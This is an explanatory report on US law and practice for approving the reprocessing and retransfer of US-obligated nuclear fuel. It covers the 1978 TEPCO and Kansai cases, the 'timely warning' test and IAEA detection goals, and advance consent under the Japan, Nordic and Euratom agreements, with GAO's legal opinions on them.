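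Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, found the department's evidence weak. He told the subcommittee that the department's evaluations had "shifted repeatedly" while its conclusion had stayed the same. He still did not know why TEPCO could not move the fuel to storage pools at its other units, or why the new racks would take so long. The department probably could not have enforced a test of physical need if it relied on the buyer's engineers to say whether the need existed.

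The second request failed the test because Kansai Electric, another Japanese utility, had enough space for the 29 tons of used fuel it wanted to send to La Hague. But it had signed its contract in 1975, when the United States approved such requests freely. It had also promised local people that the fuel would leave and faced heavy penalties if it stayed. President Carter approved the request, and the administration added a second ground for approval. It would consider requests under contracts from before 1977 if the buyer was helping to look for safer ways to deal with used fuel and the approval would directly serve non-proliferation aims. Only Japan, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain had such contracts.

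Nye defended the change as a way to keep these countries cooperating during an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which was due to last another 18 months. He also wished the United States had been able to offer storage as an alternative. US officials had not offered to take the fuel, and any such offer would have gone to Congress under Section 131f.

The Kansai case also showed that a consulted agency might be able to do little. Victor Gilinsky, another NRC commissioner, testified that the Commission was not formally consulted until Carter had already decided. He and Bradford had sent in their views earlier on their own initiative, based on informal drafts. The US government also had not seen the contract the approval depended on. Nye acknowledged that officials relied on formal statements from the governments concerned because the contracts contained commercial secrets.

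Windscale would not reprocess the TEPCO fuel for about ten years, so Bradford and Glenn wanted the United States to reassess the risk then, if the law allowed such a condition. The administration planned only to consult the British before reprocessing began, but it required a separate approval and another report to Congress before the plutonium could go back to Japan or anywhere else.

### Swiss fuel in 1995

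By the mid-1990s these reviews had become routine. In *DOE Proposed Subsequent Arrangements for Retransfer of Spent Fuel Assemblies from Switzerland*, Stoiber (1995), who ran the NRC's international office, informed the commissioners that the Mühleberg power station had asked to send 112 used fuel assemblies, containing 185 kilograms of plutonium, to Britain and 14 assemblies, containing 23 kilograms, to France. Stoiber proposed to tell the Energy Department that the Commission had no objection.

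He used a procedure called "negative consent", which the commissioners had authorised for such cases in 1992. They did not have to vote or reply, and his letter would go out after ten days unless they told him otherwise. Stoiber's staff saw no reason to object because they saw no material change since the last similar request.

The Energy Department's reasoning had hardly changed since 1978. In the TEPCO case, Nye had pointed to the countries' non-proliferation credentials, the location of the reprocessing and the American veto over the plutonium. The department relied on the same three points in the Swiss cases and again applied the stricter test to the British plant, as Bingham had insisted.

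The United States needed a separate promise from Switzerland to keep a veto over the plutonium. It had no right to approve transfers from one Euratom country to another, so once the fuel reached Britain or France, the Euratom agreement alone would not stop the plutonium from moving to, say, Germany. Bradford had raised this weakness in 1978. The department had Switzerland promise that its utility would not direct the plants to use or move the plutonium without American consent. This works as long as the plants hold the plutonium on behalf of the Swiss utility. In the later Australian cases, Orano was to own the plutonium, and the notices already stated how it would be used.

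Some of the paperwork described steps as complete before they had happened. On 22 November 1994 the department wrote to the Swiss embassy to ask for these promises in the French case. On the same day it sent other agencies a draft analysis that described the promises as already given. The draft also referred to consultations with the agencies whose views the department was only then requesting. Officials were probably reusing wording from earlier cases, which saves time but makes it harder to tell whether anyone has reviewed a request afresh.

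The department acknowledged in its analysis that the French shipment would add to the plutonium stockpile in France. President Clinton had said in 1993 that the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium and would try to stop stocks from building up, but he had also promised to keep existing commitments to Western Europe and Japan. The State Department still thought approval would best serve American non-proliferation aims.

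The 123 agreement with Euratom was due to expire in December 1995 and the one with Switzerland in August 1996. Shipments could continue until August 1996, so an agreement might lapse before all the fuel had left. The Energy Department told Stoiber's staff that if that happened, it would withdraw its consent for any fuel that had not yet moved. But it had assured the Swiss embassy that it did not intend to revoke an approval once given.

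### Numbers, delays and refusals

The published notices do not show how often the United States refuses requests, because the Energy Department publishes a notice only when it proposes to approve one. Requests that it rejects, or that buyers withdraw after being discouraged, do not appear in the Federal Register. The department labelled the two Swiss requests RTD/EU(SD)-81 and RTD/EU(SD)-82. If the numbers run in sequence, as they appear to, there had been about 80 earlier requests in that series alone.

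The timetable that McManus and Marshall described gave the agencies up to 50 days in all before the final decision, and the notice added at least 15 more. Actual cases could take much longer. TEPCO had sent the department figures to support its request by the end of March 1978, four and a half months before Congress heard of it. In the Swiss cases, the department asked for comments within 20 days. Stoiber's paper came 77 days after the British request went out to the agencies and 58 days after the French one. The utility had planned to start shipping in March and April 1995, so even a routine approval had to be requested several months ahead.

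A count of notices would also miss transfers that no longer need a request. In 2019, for example, the department set up a list of approved destinations for Britain through a subsequent arrangement announced in the Federal Register. Britain can send equipment and lower-risk material, such as unused low-enriched uranium, to the listed countries without asking each time. GAO concluded in its 1988 legal opinion that the Act does not strictly require the government to review each retransfer or act of reprocessing separately. It added that Congress had expected short-term arrangements, which would allow "meaningful congressional oversight".

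## What does the "timely warning" test require?

When the Secretaries of Energy and State judge whether an approval would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, they must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, which means learning of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Since the 1980s, officials and their critics have disagreed about whether a country's friendly politics can count as warning.

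### The wording of the test

Under Section 131b(2) of the Act, the Secretaries compare the risk after approval with the risk that exists when the country makes its request. This could make it easier to approve a shipment to a country that already has a large stock of plutonium than to one that has none.

Timely warning is the most important factor in this judgement, but it is not a separate condition. Senator Glenn's adviser Leonard Weiss explains how this came about in a paper that Glenn put into the Congressional Record (Glenn 1995, *America's Sensitive Nuclear Technology*). The first House and Senate bills made timely warning the only test. The Carter administration objected that a strict reading could rule out every form of reprocessing. It wanted officials to weigh the probability of warning alongside other factors, such as a country's non-proliferation policies. Glenn's compromise,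 which became law, allowed other factors but put timely warning first.

Glenn told the Senate in February 1978 that officials could approve a request even if they could not clearly show that warning would be timely. They would then need "a strong combination of other factors" to compensate.

Congress did not say how many days or weeks of warning were enough. The Senate committee thought the answer would vary by case. Its report described the standard as whether warning would come early enough for "an adequate diplomatic response".

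The Act mentions only bombs made by countries without nuclear weapons. GAO explained that a country with nuclear weapons has already shown it can make a bomb, so reprocessing there adds only the risk of having more plutonium to guard.

### Plants from before 1978

Under Section 131b(3), the softer rule for older plants, the Secretary of Energy can approve a request even after trying and failing to get conditions comparable to those that would pass the stricter test.

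Congress probably made this exception because the existing plants could not have passed the test. Paul Findley, the senior Republican on the House committee, said safeguards gave timely warning at reactors but not at reprocessing plants. He hoped the new standard would encourage better technology. According to Greenberg, the House committee saw the exception as temporary, until the plants' owners upgraded them. In the meantime, it expected the United States to approve reprocessing only for a compelling need, such as a severe shortage of storage space.

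The final text sets no end date for the exemption, however, so a plant that qualified in 1978 still qualifies. Representative Leggett of California, who supported the bill, complained about the exemption on the day the House passed it.

### How much time is enough?

Weiss defined timely warning with four periods:

- **Conversion time** is how long the country needs to turn the diverted material into a bomb.
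- **Detection time** is how long it takes for anyone to discover the diversion.
- **Warning time** is the conversion time minus the detection time.
- **Reaction time** is how long the United States and others need to respond effectively.

Warning is timely if the warning time is longer than the reaction time:

conversion time − detection time > reaction time

Suppose a country diverts plutonium oxide, a powder that it could turn into a bomb in three weeks. If inspectors discover the diversion after one week, the United States has two weeks' warning, which is too little if an effective response takes a month. If the plutonium were still inside used fuel and turning it into a bomb took 12 weeks, discovery after one week would leave 11 weeks, which is enough.

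The conversion time estimates in the IAEA's current Safeguards Glossary assume that the country has already built the plants it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the other parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb. The table lists them beside the agency's detection goals, which Cochran (2005) reports in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

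| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide, or unused fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran, who had challenged the TEPCO request in 1978, thought the estimate for metal was reasonable. He calculated that in 1945 Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

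Used fuel gives more warning because the country must first extract the plutonium. If it has no reprocessing plant, it must also build one. A study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that a small, crude plant would take four to six months to build and could produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week after starting up.

The House report's drafters wanted to use the case of a country with used fuel but no reprocessing plant as a guide to the minimum response time. Weiss thought this guide would have forced the United States to refuse nearly every reprocessing request. Glenn's compromise did not include it.

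### What IAEA inspectors promise

Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA aims for timely detection, rather than timely warning, of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. This is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

The 8-kilogram figure may be too high. Milhollin told Congress that the first nuclear explosion, in 1945, used about 13 pounds (6 kilograms) of plutonium. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, wanted to cut the figure to about 1 kilogram.

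The IAEA considers detection timely if it comes within about the conversion time. If a country needed three weeks to make a bomb, inspectors who discovered the diversion on the last day would meet that standard, but nobody would have time to respond. The agency must also evaluate its inspectors' findings before it reports a diversion, which Milhollin said takes months. American intelligence might find out sooner, but he called that a matter of chance.

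The one-month goal in the table is longer than the conversion time for separated plutonium. Cochran also thought a month was too short for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and for the board to go to the United Nations Security Council. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied. So even if the IAEA did everything it had promised, the United States might not get timely warning.

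### Eighty kilograms in doubt

Inspectors may also be unable to tell whether a diversion has happened at all. A large commercial plant might reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that is plutonium, so the plant separates about 8 tonnes. Milhollin estimated that even the best measurement theoretically possible would be uncertain by 1 per cent either way. One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

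Inspectors check a plant by comparing the plutonium on its books with the plutonium they can find. They call the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 kilograms in used fuel and ships out 7,900 kilograms. It should have 300 kilograms left, but a count finds only 260. Measurement error could easily explain the missing 40 kilograms, but someone could also have taken them. By the IAEA's figure, 40 kilograms would be enough for five bombs.

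Where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, so some difference is normal.

The 80 kilograms are a margin within which a theft could look like a measurement error, and may not be missing at all. Cochran used a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent, which would put the margin at 40 to 80 kilograms. He estimated that a government with a large plant could take 8 kilograms in about a month without the IAEA noticing. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, which do not depend on measuring the plutonium, so the margin alone probably exaggerates how much anyone could take in secret.

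In its comments on the proposed 1987 agreement with Japan, the NRC warned that 200 to 300 kilograms of plutonium, or at least 25 significant quantities, could remain unaccounted for each year.

An undetected diversion gives no warning, however long it takes to make a bomb. Cochran therefore argued that the longer conversion time for used fuel should not apply to countries with their own reprocessing plant, because they could secretly take plutonium that the plant had already separated.

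If officials look only at technical factors, separated plutonium in a country without nuclear weapons will usually fail the timely warning test. The Carter administration anticipated this in 1977, when its spokesman, Philip Farley, told senators that more and more countries would be able to make a bomb fairly quickly, so the United States could expect very limited warning.

### Can politics provide warning?

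The argument over political factors began with a 1984 shipment of plutonium from France to Japan. It was the first major transfer of plutonium from American fuel to a country without nuclear weapons since the 1978 Act. The Energy and State Departments found that there would be timely warning, citing favourable political factors in relations with Japan, but gave no detailed analysis.

The NRC agreed that the shipment would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation, but it disagreed with the reasoning. Its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, wrote to the Energy Secretary that Congress had meant timely warning to be "essentially a technical matter". He thought officials should first look at the safeguards and how easily someone could use the material in a bomb, and consider politics only when judging the overall risk.

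The Reagan administration explained its own reading more fully in 1987, in its analysis of the new agreement with Japan. The Act did not list what officials had to consider, so the administration thought political and other factors could count if they helped to detect a diversion. It looked at Japan's industry, scientific skills, research programmes and nuclear material, as well as safeguards, trade and politics. It accepted that Japan had enough material for a bomb and had, or could get, much of the technology. But to build one, Japan would have to reassign key staff and buy special equipment abroad, and the administration expected to notice these steps.

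That argument fits the Act better than a general appeal to friendship because it concerns timing. Buying equipment abroad takes a while and is hard to hide. But the IAEA bases its conversion times on the assumption that the country has already done all this in secret, so the two approaches can lead to very different conclusions about the same country.

Weiss thought Congress had meant officials to assume the worst case, in which nobody suspects a diversion until safeguards detect a loss. He accepted that politics affects how fast other countries can respond, and that intelligence could reveal a plan in advance. If a country needed three weeks to make a bomb and spies learned of the plan ten weeks before the diversion, the United States would have 13 weeks' warning. But Weiss argued that if the United States suspected a diversion before the shipment, it would refuse permission. He also found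 no sign that Congress had counted on a long gap between a shipment and a diversion.

The last point is the weakest part of his case. Plutonium can stay in storage for years, and if a hostile government took power in that time, that would be a real warning. But the Act requires officials to consider whether the reprocessing or transfer will take place "under conditions that will ensure" timely warning. Inspections and accurate measurements at a plant fit that wording better than the hope that a country's politics will change slowly and in public.

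Milhollin objected on different grounds that, under the proposed agreement with Japan, a worrying change in Japanese politics would not have given the United States a right to take back the plutonium. The United States would have had to wait for Japan to break the agreement, perhaps by diverting the material. This is a strong criticism of the agreement, but it does not settle what the Act means, because the Senate report referred to a diplomatic response, and a government can put pressure on an ally without a legal right to the ally's plutonium.

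GAO, which found that the Japan agreement failed the test, took a middle position. It thought officials could consider political factors, but only if these helped them learn of a planned diversion or affected how quickly they could respond. Officials still had to assess conversion time, which GAO called "crucial".

### The redundancy argument

The NRC, Weiss and Greenberg all argued that the administration's reading counted politics twice. The Senate report had listed four other factors that officials could weigh when they judged the overall risk:

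- the country's commitment to non-proliferation
- its security ties with the United States
- the stability of its government and its military position
- its energy resources.

If friendly relations already counted as timely warning, Congress would have had little reason to list them separately, and political factors would become the "foremost" consideration in practice. Greenberg added that courts try not to read a law in a way that makes part of it redundant.

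This is a good argument against treating a country's reliability as a form of warning. A reliable government may be very unlikely to divert plutonium, but that does not mean anyone would find out in time if it did. The argument is weaker against GAO's reading, because the same fact can affect both reliability and warning. A free press, for example, may make a government more reliable by making it less likely to start a secret weapons programme, and may also improve warning by making such a programme easier to discover.

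The administration's best evidence was a September 1977 State Department letter to the Senate committee, which described timely warning as depending partly on "the inherent risk of proliferation in the country concerned". Weiss replied that the letter did not explain the phrase and that nobody had discussed it in the debates. Farley had linked warning to a country's technical abilities when he explained the policy to senators. One phrase in a letter is weak evidence for a reading that makes the Senate's own list largely unnecessary.

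Under any of these readings, the Secretaries could have approved the shipments to Japan. On the technical reading, they would have had to admit that the warning time was probably too short and then explain why other factors made up for it. The political reading let them avoid that admission. Glenn complained in 1995 that successive administrations had made the standard "virtually meaningless".

Greenberg wrote in 2019 that courts would probably not overturn the looser reading, partly because they deferred to agencies when a law was unclear. The Supreme Court ended that general practice in 2024. But Greenberg also pointed out that Congress had for years accepted agreements based on the looser reading, which would still help the government in court.

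## How did the United States come to give consent decades in advance, and was it lawful?

Under President Carter, officials gave consent case by case, approving or refusing one shipment or batch of fuel at a time. The Reagan administration began to offer some countries advance consent instead, also called programmatic consent, in which the United States approves a whole class of activities beforehand, usually for the life of an agreement. By 1996, Japan and the Euratom countries could reprocess US-obligated fuel at home for 30 years without asking again. Critics have argued since the 1980s that this is not the "prior approval" that Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires.

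### The Reagan policy

On 16 July 1981 President Reagan announced that the United States would "not inhibit or set back civil reprocessing" in countries with advanced nuclear power programmes if it did not create a proliferation risk. He also told officials to act quickly on requests that met the legal requirements. According to Greenberg, the administration then spent almost a year on the details, which the State Department announced on 9 June 1982. That September, Ambassador Richard Kennedy told the Senate that the United States was offering Japan and Euratom long-term approval for reprocessing, and that other partners could get advance consent to send used fuel to Britain and France if the plants there met the legal criteria.

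By then, Carter's attempt to talk allies out of reprocessing had failed. The international study of the fuel cycle, which Nye had been anxious not to disrupt in 1978, ended in February 1980. In a legal opinion for Senator Glenn, GAO (1988) explained that the United States had wanted the study to persuade its allies to hold back from reprocessing. Instead, the study concluded that many fuel cycles depended on reprocessing, and that cycles that reprocessed and reused plutonium were no riskier than others.

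Case-by-case consent was also straining relations with buyers. Euratom members saw strict American control as an intrusion into their own decisions, and delays in approving requests apparently made this worse, as GAO reported in 1996. Japan wanted terms it could rely on for decades. The Carter administration had approved the TEPCO and Kansai requests after long arguments, so the United States was annoying close allies with a control it seldom used to refuse them. This is a good argument for faster decisions but a weaker one for deciding only once in 30 years, because a country's politics and technology can change a great deal in that time.

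### Sweden, Norway and Finland

Reagan sent agreements with Sweden and Norway to Congress in January 1984, and both took effect that April. An agreement with Finland followed in 1985. Each was to last 30 years, and each stated that the buyer could retransfer or reprocess US-obligated fuel only if both governments agreed. In an agreed minute attached to the text, the United States then agreed in advance to one use of the fuel. Sweden, for example, could send it to Sellafield in Britain (formerly Windscale) or La Hague in France for reprocessing, on three conditions:

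- Sweden would keep records of the shipments and notify the United States of each one.
- Before shipping, it would confirm that the US agreement with Euratom would cover the fuel while it was abroad.
- It would keep the right to decide what happened to the plutonium, and would get American agreement before anyone used it or moved it to Sweden or elsewhere.

The most important condition barred the three countries, none of which had nuclear weapons, from bringing their plutonium home without a new American approval. GAO presumed that any request for that approval would go through the ordinary Section 131 procedure, with a report to Congress.

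The United States could also end its consent if it considered that "exceptional circumstances" required this. The minute's list of such circumstances was not exhaustive, and it included a finding by either government that continuing the arrangement would significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

Greenberg, who opposes advance consent, calls the narrow scope of these agreements their "saving grace". He still thinks they did lasting damage by setting a precedent for other countries to demand the same treatment.

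### Japan

The agreement with Japan went much further. The two governments signed the main text on 4 November 1987 and put the consents in a separate implementing agreement. The main text gave the United States a consent right by allowing Japan to reprocess US-obligated fuel "if the parties agree". In Article 1 of the implementing agreement, the parties "hereby agree", which gave US consent in advance for the next 30 years.

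The implementing agreement, which GAO reprinted with its legal opinion, approved these activities:

- reprocessing at listed plants in Japan, beginning with the one at Tokai-mura
- storing plutonium at listed sites in Japan
- sending used fuel to Sellafield and La Hague for reprocessing
- bringing the separated plutonium back to Japan
- sending unused natural and low-enriched uranium to approved countries.

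Before each return of plutonium, Japan had to give written notice and confirm that the transport followed agreed security guidelines. Shipments under 2 kilograms fell outside the advance consent and needed separate approval, presumably because a few large shipments are easier to guard than many small ones.

The consents also covered plants that did not yet exist. An annex listed facilities that Japan was planning or building, including reprocessing plants, fuel factories and reactors. When one was ready, Japan would notify the United States, which had 30 days to acknowledge the notice. The United States could confirm only that it had received the notice, so it could not use the acknowledgement to object. But adding a plant in another country required both governments to agree.

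The United States kept some influence over new Japanese plants through the rules on safeguards. Before adding a planned reprocessing plant to the list, Japan normally had to confirm that inspections there would follow a "safeguards concept" that the two governments had agreed on. American officials could reject the concept if they thought inspectors could not monitor the plant properly. But if inspectors were already using suitable safeguards at a listed Japanese plant, Japan could add another plant by confirming that the new plant's safeguards would be the same in all significant respects. Both governments had also promised to settle a plant's safeguards early enough to avoid delaying its opening.

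Under Article 3, either government could suspend its consent to prevent "exceptional cases" from significantly increasing the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security. Examples included withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and materially breaching an IAEA safeguards agreement. A suspension required "the most extreme circumstances" and a decision at the highest levels of government, and it had to be as limited and as short as possible. The two governments had to consult first, and the one suspending its consent had to consider the economic effects.

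The Swedish minute had allowed the United States to withdraw its consent once it judged that the risk had risen significantly. To withdraw consent from Japan, it also had to judge the case extreme. A gradual change, such as a plutonium stockpile growing faster than Japan could use it, would have been hard to describe as extreme.

### Euratom

The United States was in a weaker position with Euratom. The old agreement predated the 1978 Act and gave the United States no right of approval over reprocessing in Europe. Successive presidents waived the Act's requirements every year so that exports could continue. To gain approval rights, the United States needed the Europeans to accept a new agreement.

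The two sides signed the new agreement in November 1995. President Clinton recommended it in a message printed in *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (U.S. Congress, 1995). He called the Europeans' non-proliferation credentials "impeccable" and said all the member states were close allies or friends. He also stressed that the controls applied equally to both sides and did not imply distrust.

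Under Article 8, reprocessing "may be carried out" at plants that each side lists in an annex. The article does not mention American consent, but GAO read the phrase as giving it in advance. Article 13 of the text published in the Official Journal of the European Communities supports this reading, because it refers to a party suspending "its consent" to these activities.

Euratom's list contained four reprocessing plants, at La Hague and Marcoule in France and at Sellafield and Dounreay in Britain. It also included nine plants in Belgium, Germany, France and Britain that converted plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or made either into fuel. The United States listed no reprocessing plants.

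As with Japan, Euratom could add a plant by sending a notice, and the United States could only acknowledge receiving it. The notice had to confirm that the plant would have Euratom safeguards, adequate physical security and, where IAEA inspections applied, suitable arrangements with the agency. The United States could ask to discuss the plans, but Euratom did not need US agreement on a safeguards concept. Euratom could add a reprocessing plant in any member country, including one without nuclear weapons.

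A third list covered storage sites for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Euratom asked the United States to keep the list confidential, so Clinton sent it separately to the two committees of Congress.

#### Transfers outside Euratom

The United States kept more control over material leaving Euratom. Each side gave the other a list of countries that could receive natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and equipment without further consent. To receive US-obligated items, a country needed effective non-proliferation commitments and its own agreement with the United States. Either side could remove a country from its list after consulting the other, but not to gain a commercial advantage or obstruct the other's nuclear programme.

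For used fuel and plutonium, the two sides exchanged no lists at the start. Euratom could ask for a list later or request approval for a particular transfer. It could still keep sending plutonium to Japan under consents the United States had given in 1988.

#### Suspending the European consents

Clinton told Congress that the United States could suspend its approval if reprocessing stopped meeting the criteria in American law. The agreed minute makes suspension much harder, because it requires "objective evidence" of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. The cause must also be at least as serious as the minute's examples, which include a nuclear explosion by a member state without nuclear weapons, a material violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acts of war that severely and directly threaten the safety of the material.

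Only the President can decide to suspend consent, after Cabinet-level consultations. Events outside Europe count only if they would clearly make the European activities dangerous. The United States may not suspend its consent because it dislikes a country's choice of fuel cycle.

Several other terms make the clause hard to use. A suspension must cover all the listed reprocessing and plutonium plants, so the United States cannot suspend consent for just one badly guarded plant. If it suspends for a reason less serious than the examples, Euratom may end cooperation altogether. During a suspension, Euratom may treat an amount of material equal to its 1996 stock as if the earlier agreements still applied. Euratom's own earlier agreement gave the United States no right to approve reprocessing, so much of that material could probably still be reprocessed.

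GAO found it difficult to imagine a situation serious enough to justify a suspension, but added that the old agreement had contained no right of suspension. On paper, the new Euratom terms gave the United States more control than the old ones, though well short of what Congress had asked for in 1978.

#### After the first 30 years

The agreement took effect on 12 April 1996, and its initial 30-year term ended on 12 April 2026. Under Article 14, it continues for five years at a time after that unless one side gives six months' notice. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, a list of partners dated December 2024, also records "rolling 5-year extensions". Either side would have had to give notice by October 2025 to stop the first extension. Kerr and Nikitin still counted Euratom among America's partners in September 2026, so the agreement has evidently continued,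 along with its advance consents, and the current period should run until April 2031.

The end of a period is the only time the United States can try to leave without first showing that Euratom has broken a promise or that an emergency exists. Even then, giving notice does not by itself cancel the consents, and the two sides must discuss which rights should survive. If they cannot agree, the reprocessing terms continue to cover the 1996 stock only as far as the earlier agreements did, and an arbitral tribunal decides which other rights survive for newer material. The whole agreement stays in force until the tribunal rules or the two sides settle.

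### GAO's opinions of 1988

Senator Glenn doubted that the Nordic agreements were legal, and GAO wrote him its first opinion on advance consent. The opinion is dated 28 January 1988, though some later accounts may suggest 1985, when the Finnish agreement went to Congress.

Although Congress had expected short-term approvals, GAO found nothing in the Act that specified which document must contain an approval or prohibited long-term approvals. An administration could therefore give long-term consent in a 123 agreement. Section 131 still applied, because under that section its requirements are in addition to those elsewhere in the Act. Officials therefore still had to assess timely warning and the risk of proliferation.

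The Nordic agreements passed. Reprocessing would take place only in Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons, and the plutonium could not leave without another American approval. The United States could also end its consent immediately if circumstances changed.

GAO was more satisfied with the terms than with the procedure. The administration had not published a notice in the Federal Register, and GAO found no sign that it had consulted the Defense Department. The administration had also told Congress that the risk would not increase significantly, without providing an adequate analysis. GAO warned that consents for reprocessing in countries without nuclear weapons, or for returning plutonium to them, might not meet the legal requirements.

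A month later, on 29 February 1988, GAO told Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the Japan agreement did not meet the legal requirements, and gave two main reasons.

GAO thought the implementing agreement made Japan's promises under Section 123 meaningless, because Japan could carry out the covered activities for 30 years without further approval. The House committee had wanted the right of approval to be "unqualified" and stated "unambiguously". GAO did not accept the suspension clause as a substitute, because the clause would let the United States respond only in an extreme case and after the activity had begun.

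GAO also found that the agreement failed the timely warning test. It did not believe anyone could confidently predict Japan's technical abilities, its relations with the United States and the quality of safeguards over 30 years. Japan also had not built some of the plants, and nobody had worked out how to safeguard them. The route for bringing plutonium back from Europe was undecided, and engineers had not yet designed the casks to carry it.

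One of the administration's replies was that Congress would have more time to review the consents, up to 90 days of session instead of 15. GAO answered that one review in 30 years gave Congress less control than a shorter review of each request.

The administration also saw no real difference between promising to approve reprocessing under certain conditions and approving it at once under the same conditions, since either way reprocessing could continue only while the conditions held. But the two approaches differ in who has to act if something goes wrong. Japan must wait for US approval under case-by-case consent, whereas advance consent lets it continue until the United States decides to stop it, and an American president may be reluctant to accuse an ally of creating an extreme danger.

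### The Senate vote

Many members of Congress shared GAO's doubts about the Japan agreement. In December 1987, 15 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and 23 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a majority of each, wrote to Reagan to object. They wanted him to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it as an exempt agreement, which could take effect only if Congress voted for it. The Secretary of Defense opposed the agreement, and the NRC did not support it, partly because of the consent for future plutonium plants. The State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported it.

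Reagan did not have to follow the committees' advice. The Congressional Research Service concluded in January 1988 that Congress would probably need to pass a law to stop the agreement or require case-by-case approval. On 21 March the Senate rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30. The agreement took effect that year.

Most senators who voted were unwilling to block the agreement, but some could have doubted that it was lawful and still not wanted a quarrel with Japan. Even if the Senate had passed the resolution, the House would have had to agree, and Reagan could have vetoed it.

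### GAO's opinion of 1996

GAO reached the opposite conclusion on the Euratom agreement, finding in its opinion of 1 March 1996 that Article 8 and the agreed minute together satisfied Section 123's requirements on retransfer, reprocessing and storage. GAO's *EURATOM* (1996), a follow-up that May, confirmed that the agreement permitted advance consents. The NRC had changed its position too. In Jackson (1995), its chairman told Clinton that the agreement had every provision the law required and recommended that he approve it.

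GAO explained that its objection to the Japan agreement had depended on that agreement's terms and the circumstances of trade with Japan at the time. It also noted that Congress had not changed the law in the nearly eight years since.

The location of the plants accounts for some of the difference. All four European reprocessing plants were in countries with nuclear weapons, whereas the Japan agreement allowed reprocessing in a country without them. GAO gave this distinction a lot of weight in 1988. But the Euratom consents also covered plants in Belgium and Germany that handled plutonium, and Euratom could add reprocessing plants elsewhere by giving notice.

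The members of Congress who requested the 1996 review also asked a narrower question, whether the agreement met certain requirements of Section 123, and GAO did not do its own assessment of timely warning. This is why the 1996 opinion does not repeat the warning about predicting 30 years ahead.

It does not fully explain the change, because GAO had found that the Japan agreement also failed to meet Section 123. GAO had objected that the consents lasted for the life of the agreement, covered future plants and left the United States with only an emergency right of suspension. The Euratom agreement has all of these features, and its suspension clause is in some respects harder to use. GAO described these features in 1996 but did not explain why they were now acceptable. The two opinions are hard to reconcile on the law alone. Congress had seen a broad advance consent take effect and had done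 nothing to prevent another, which probably influenced GAO.

### Greenberg's case against advance consent

Greenberg goes further than GAO and argues that the Act does not allow such consents at all. He points out that an agreement in which the United States permits all future reprocessing is hardly different from one with no consent requirement. If the President wanted such an agreement, he could have exempted it from paragraph (7) of Section 123a and asked Congress to vote for it. No president did this for any of the advance consents.

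He also relies on the order of events in the Act. Section 131 calls the approval a "subsequent" arrangement "under" an agreement, which suggests that the approval comes after the agreement. Senator James McClure made the same point when the Senate debated the bill in 1978.

Greenberg's best evidence is probably that in 1978 Congress deliberately removed the exception for retransfers "specified in the agreement". That change achieved very little if negotiators can still specify in the agreement which retransfers are allowed. This evidence is more persuasive on retransfers than on reprocessing, which the old law did not specifically mention.

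Greenberg's argument from Section 131b(2) is less decisive. He takes the comparison with the risk "at the time that approval is requested" to require a separate review whenever a buyer wants to reprocess fuel. But the phrase could also set a single baseline. If Japan requested 30 years of approval in 1987, officials would have to find that the risk would not rise significantly above its 1987 level at any time until 2018. The Act does not expressly forbid such a long forecast, but officials would need good evidence for it.

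The government's strongest reply is still that the Act requires approval before the activity but does not say how long before. GAO accepted this argument in January 1988. The Nordic agreements show that advance consent can leave the buyer with real restrictions. They included named plants, reporting duties and an American veto over plutonium, and an agreement with no consent requirement would have had none of these.

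Greenberg also goes too far in writing that the Euratom agreement provides no consent rights. Euratom still needs US approval for many transfers of used fuel and plutonium to other countries. His criticism is much more accurate for reprocessing inside Euratom, where the United States can receive notices about new plants and take part in consultations but has no ordinary way to refuse.

### What would a court do now?

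Senator Alan Cranston, Representatives Howard Wolpe and Michael Barnes, and six public interest groups sued to stop the advance consent in the Nordic agreements. In *Cranston v. Reagan* (1985), a federal district court in Washington dismissed the case as a political question, meaning a dispute for Congress and the President to settle. The court did not decide whether the agreements were lawful, and nobody appealed.

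This decision came from one trial court, so it does not bind other judges. In a 1986 case about Japanese whaling, the Supreme Court held that courts could interpret a law even when the answer affected foreign relations. A new challenge might therefore get further than Cranston's did, but the challengers would also have to show that the consents harmed them in a way a court could remedy.

In 2019, Greenberg expected courts to defer to agencies, a practice based on the 1984 case *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. They can still give weight to the government's view, especially if officials adopted it soon after the law passed and have kept to it.

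The history of advance consent only partly supports the government on this point. Officials who carried out the Act in 1978 told Congress that they would consider requests case by case, which they said reinforced the Act's purpose. The Reagan administration changed this approach four years later. The Clinton administration kept the new interpretation and used it in the Euratom agreement, so administrations of both parties have supported it.

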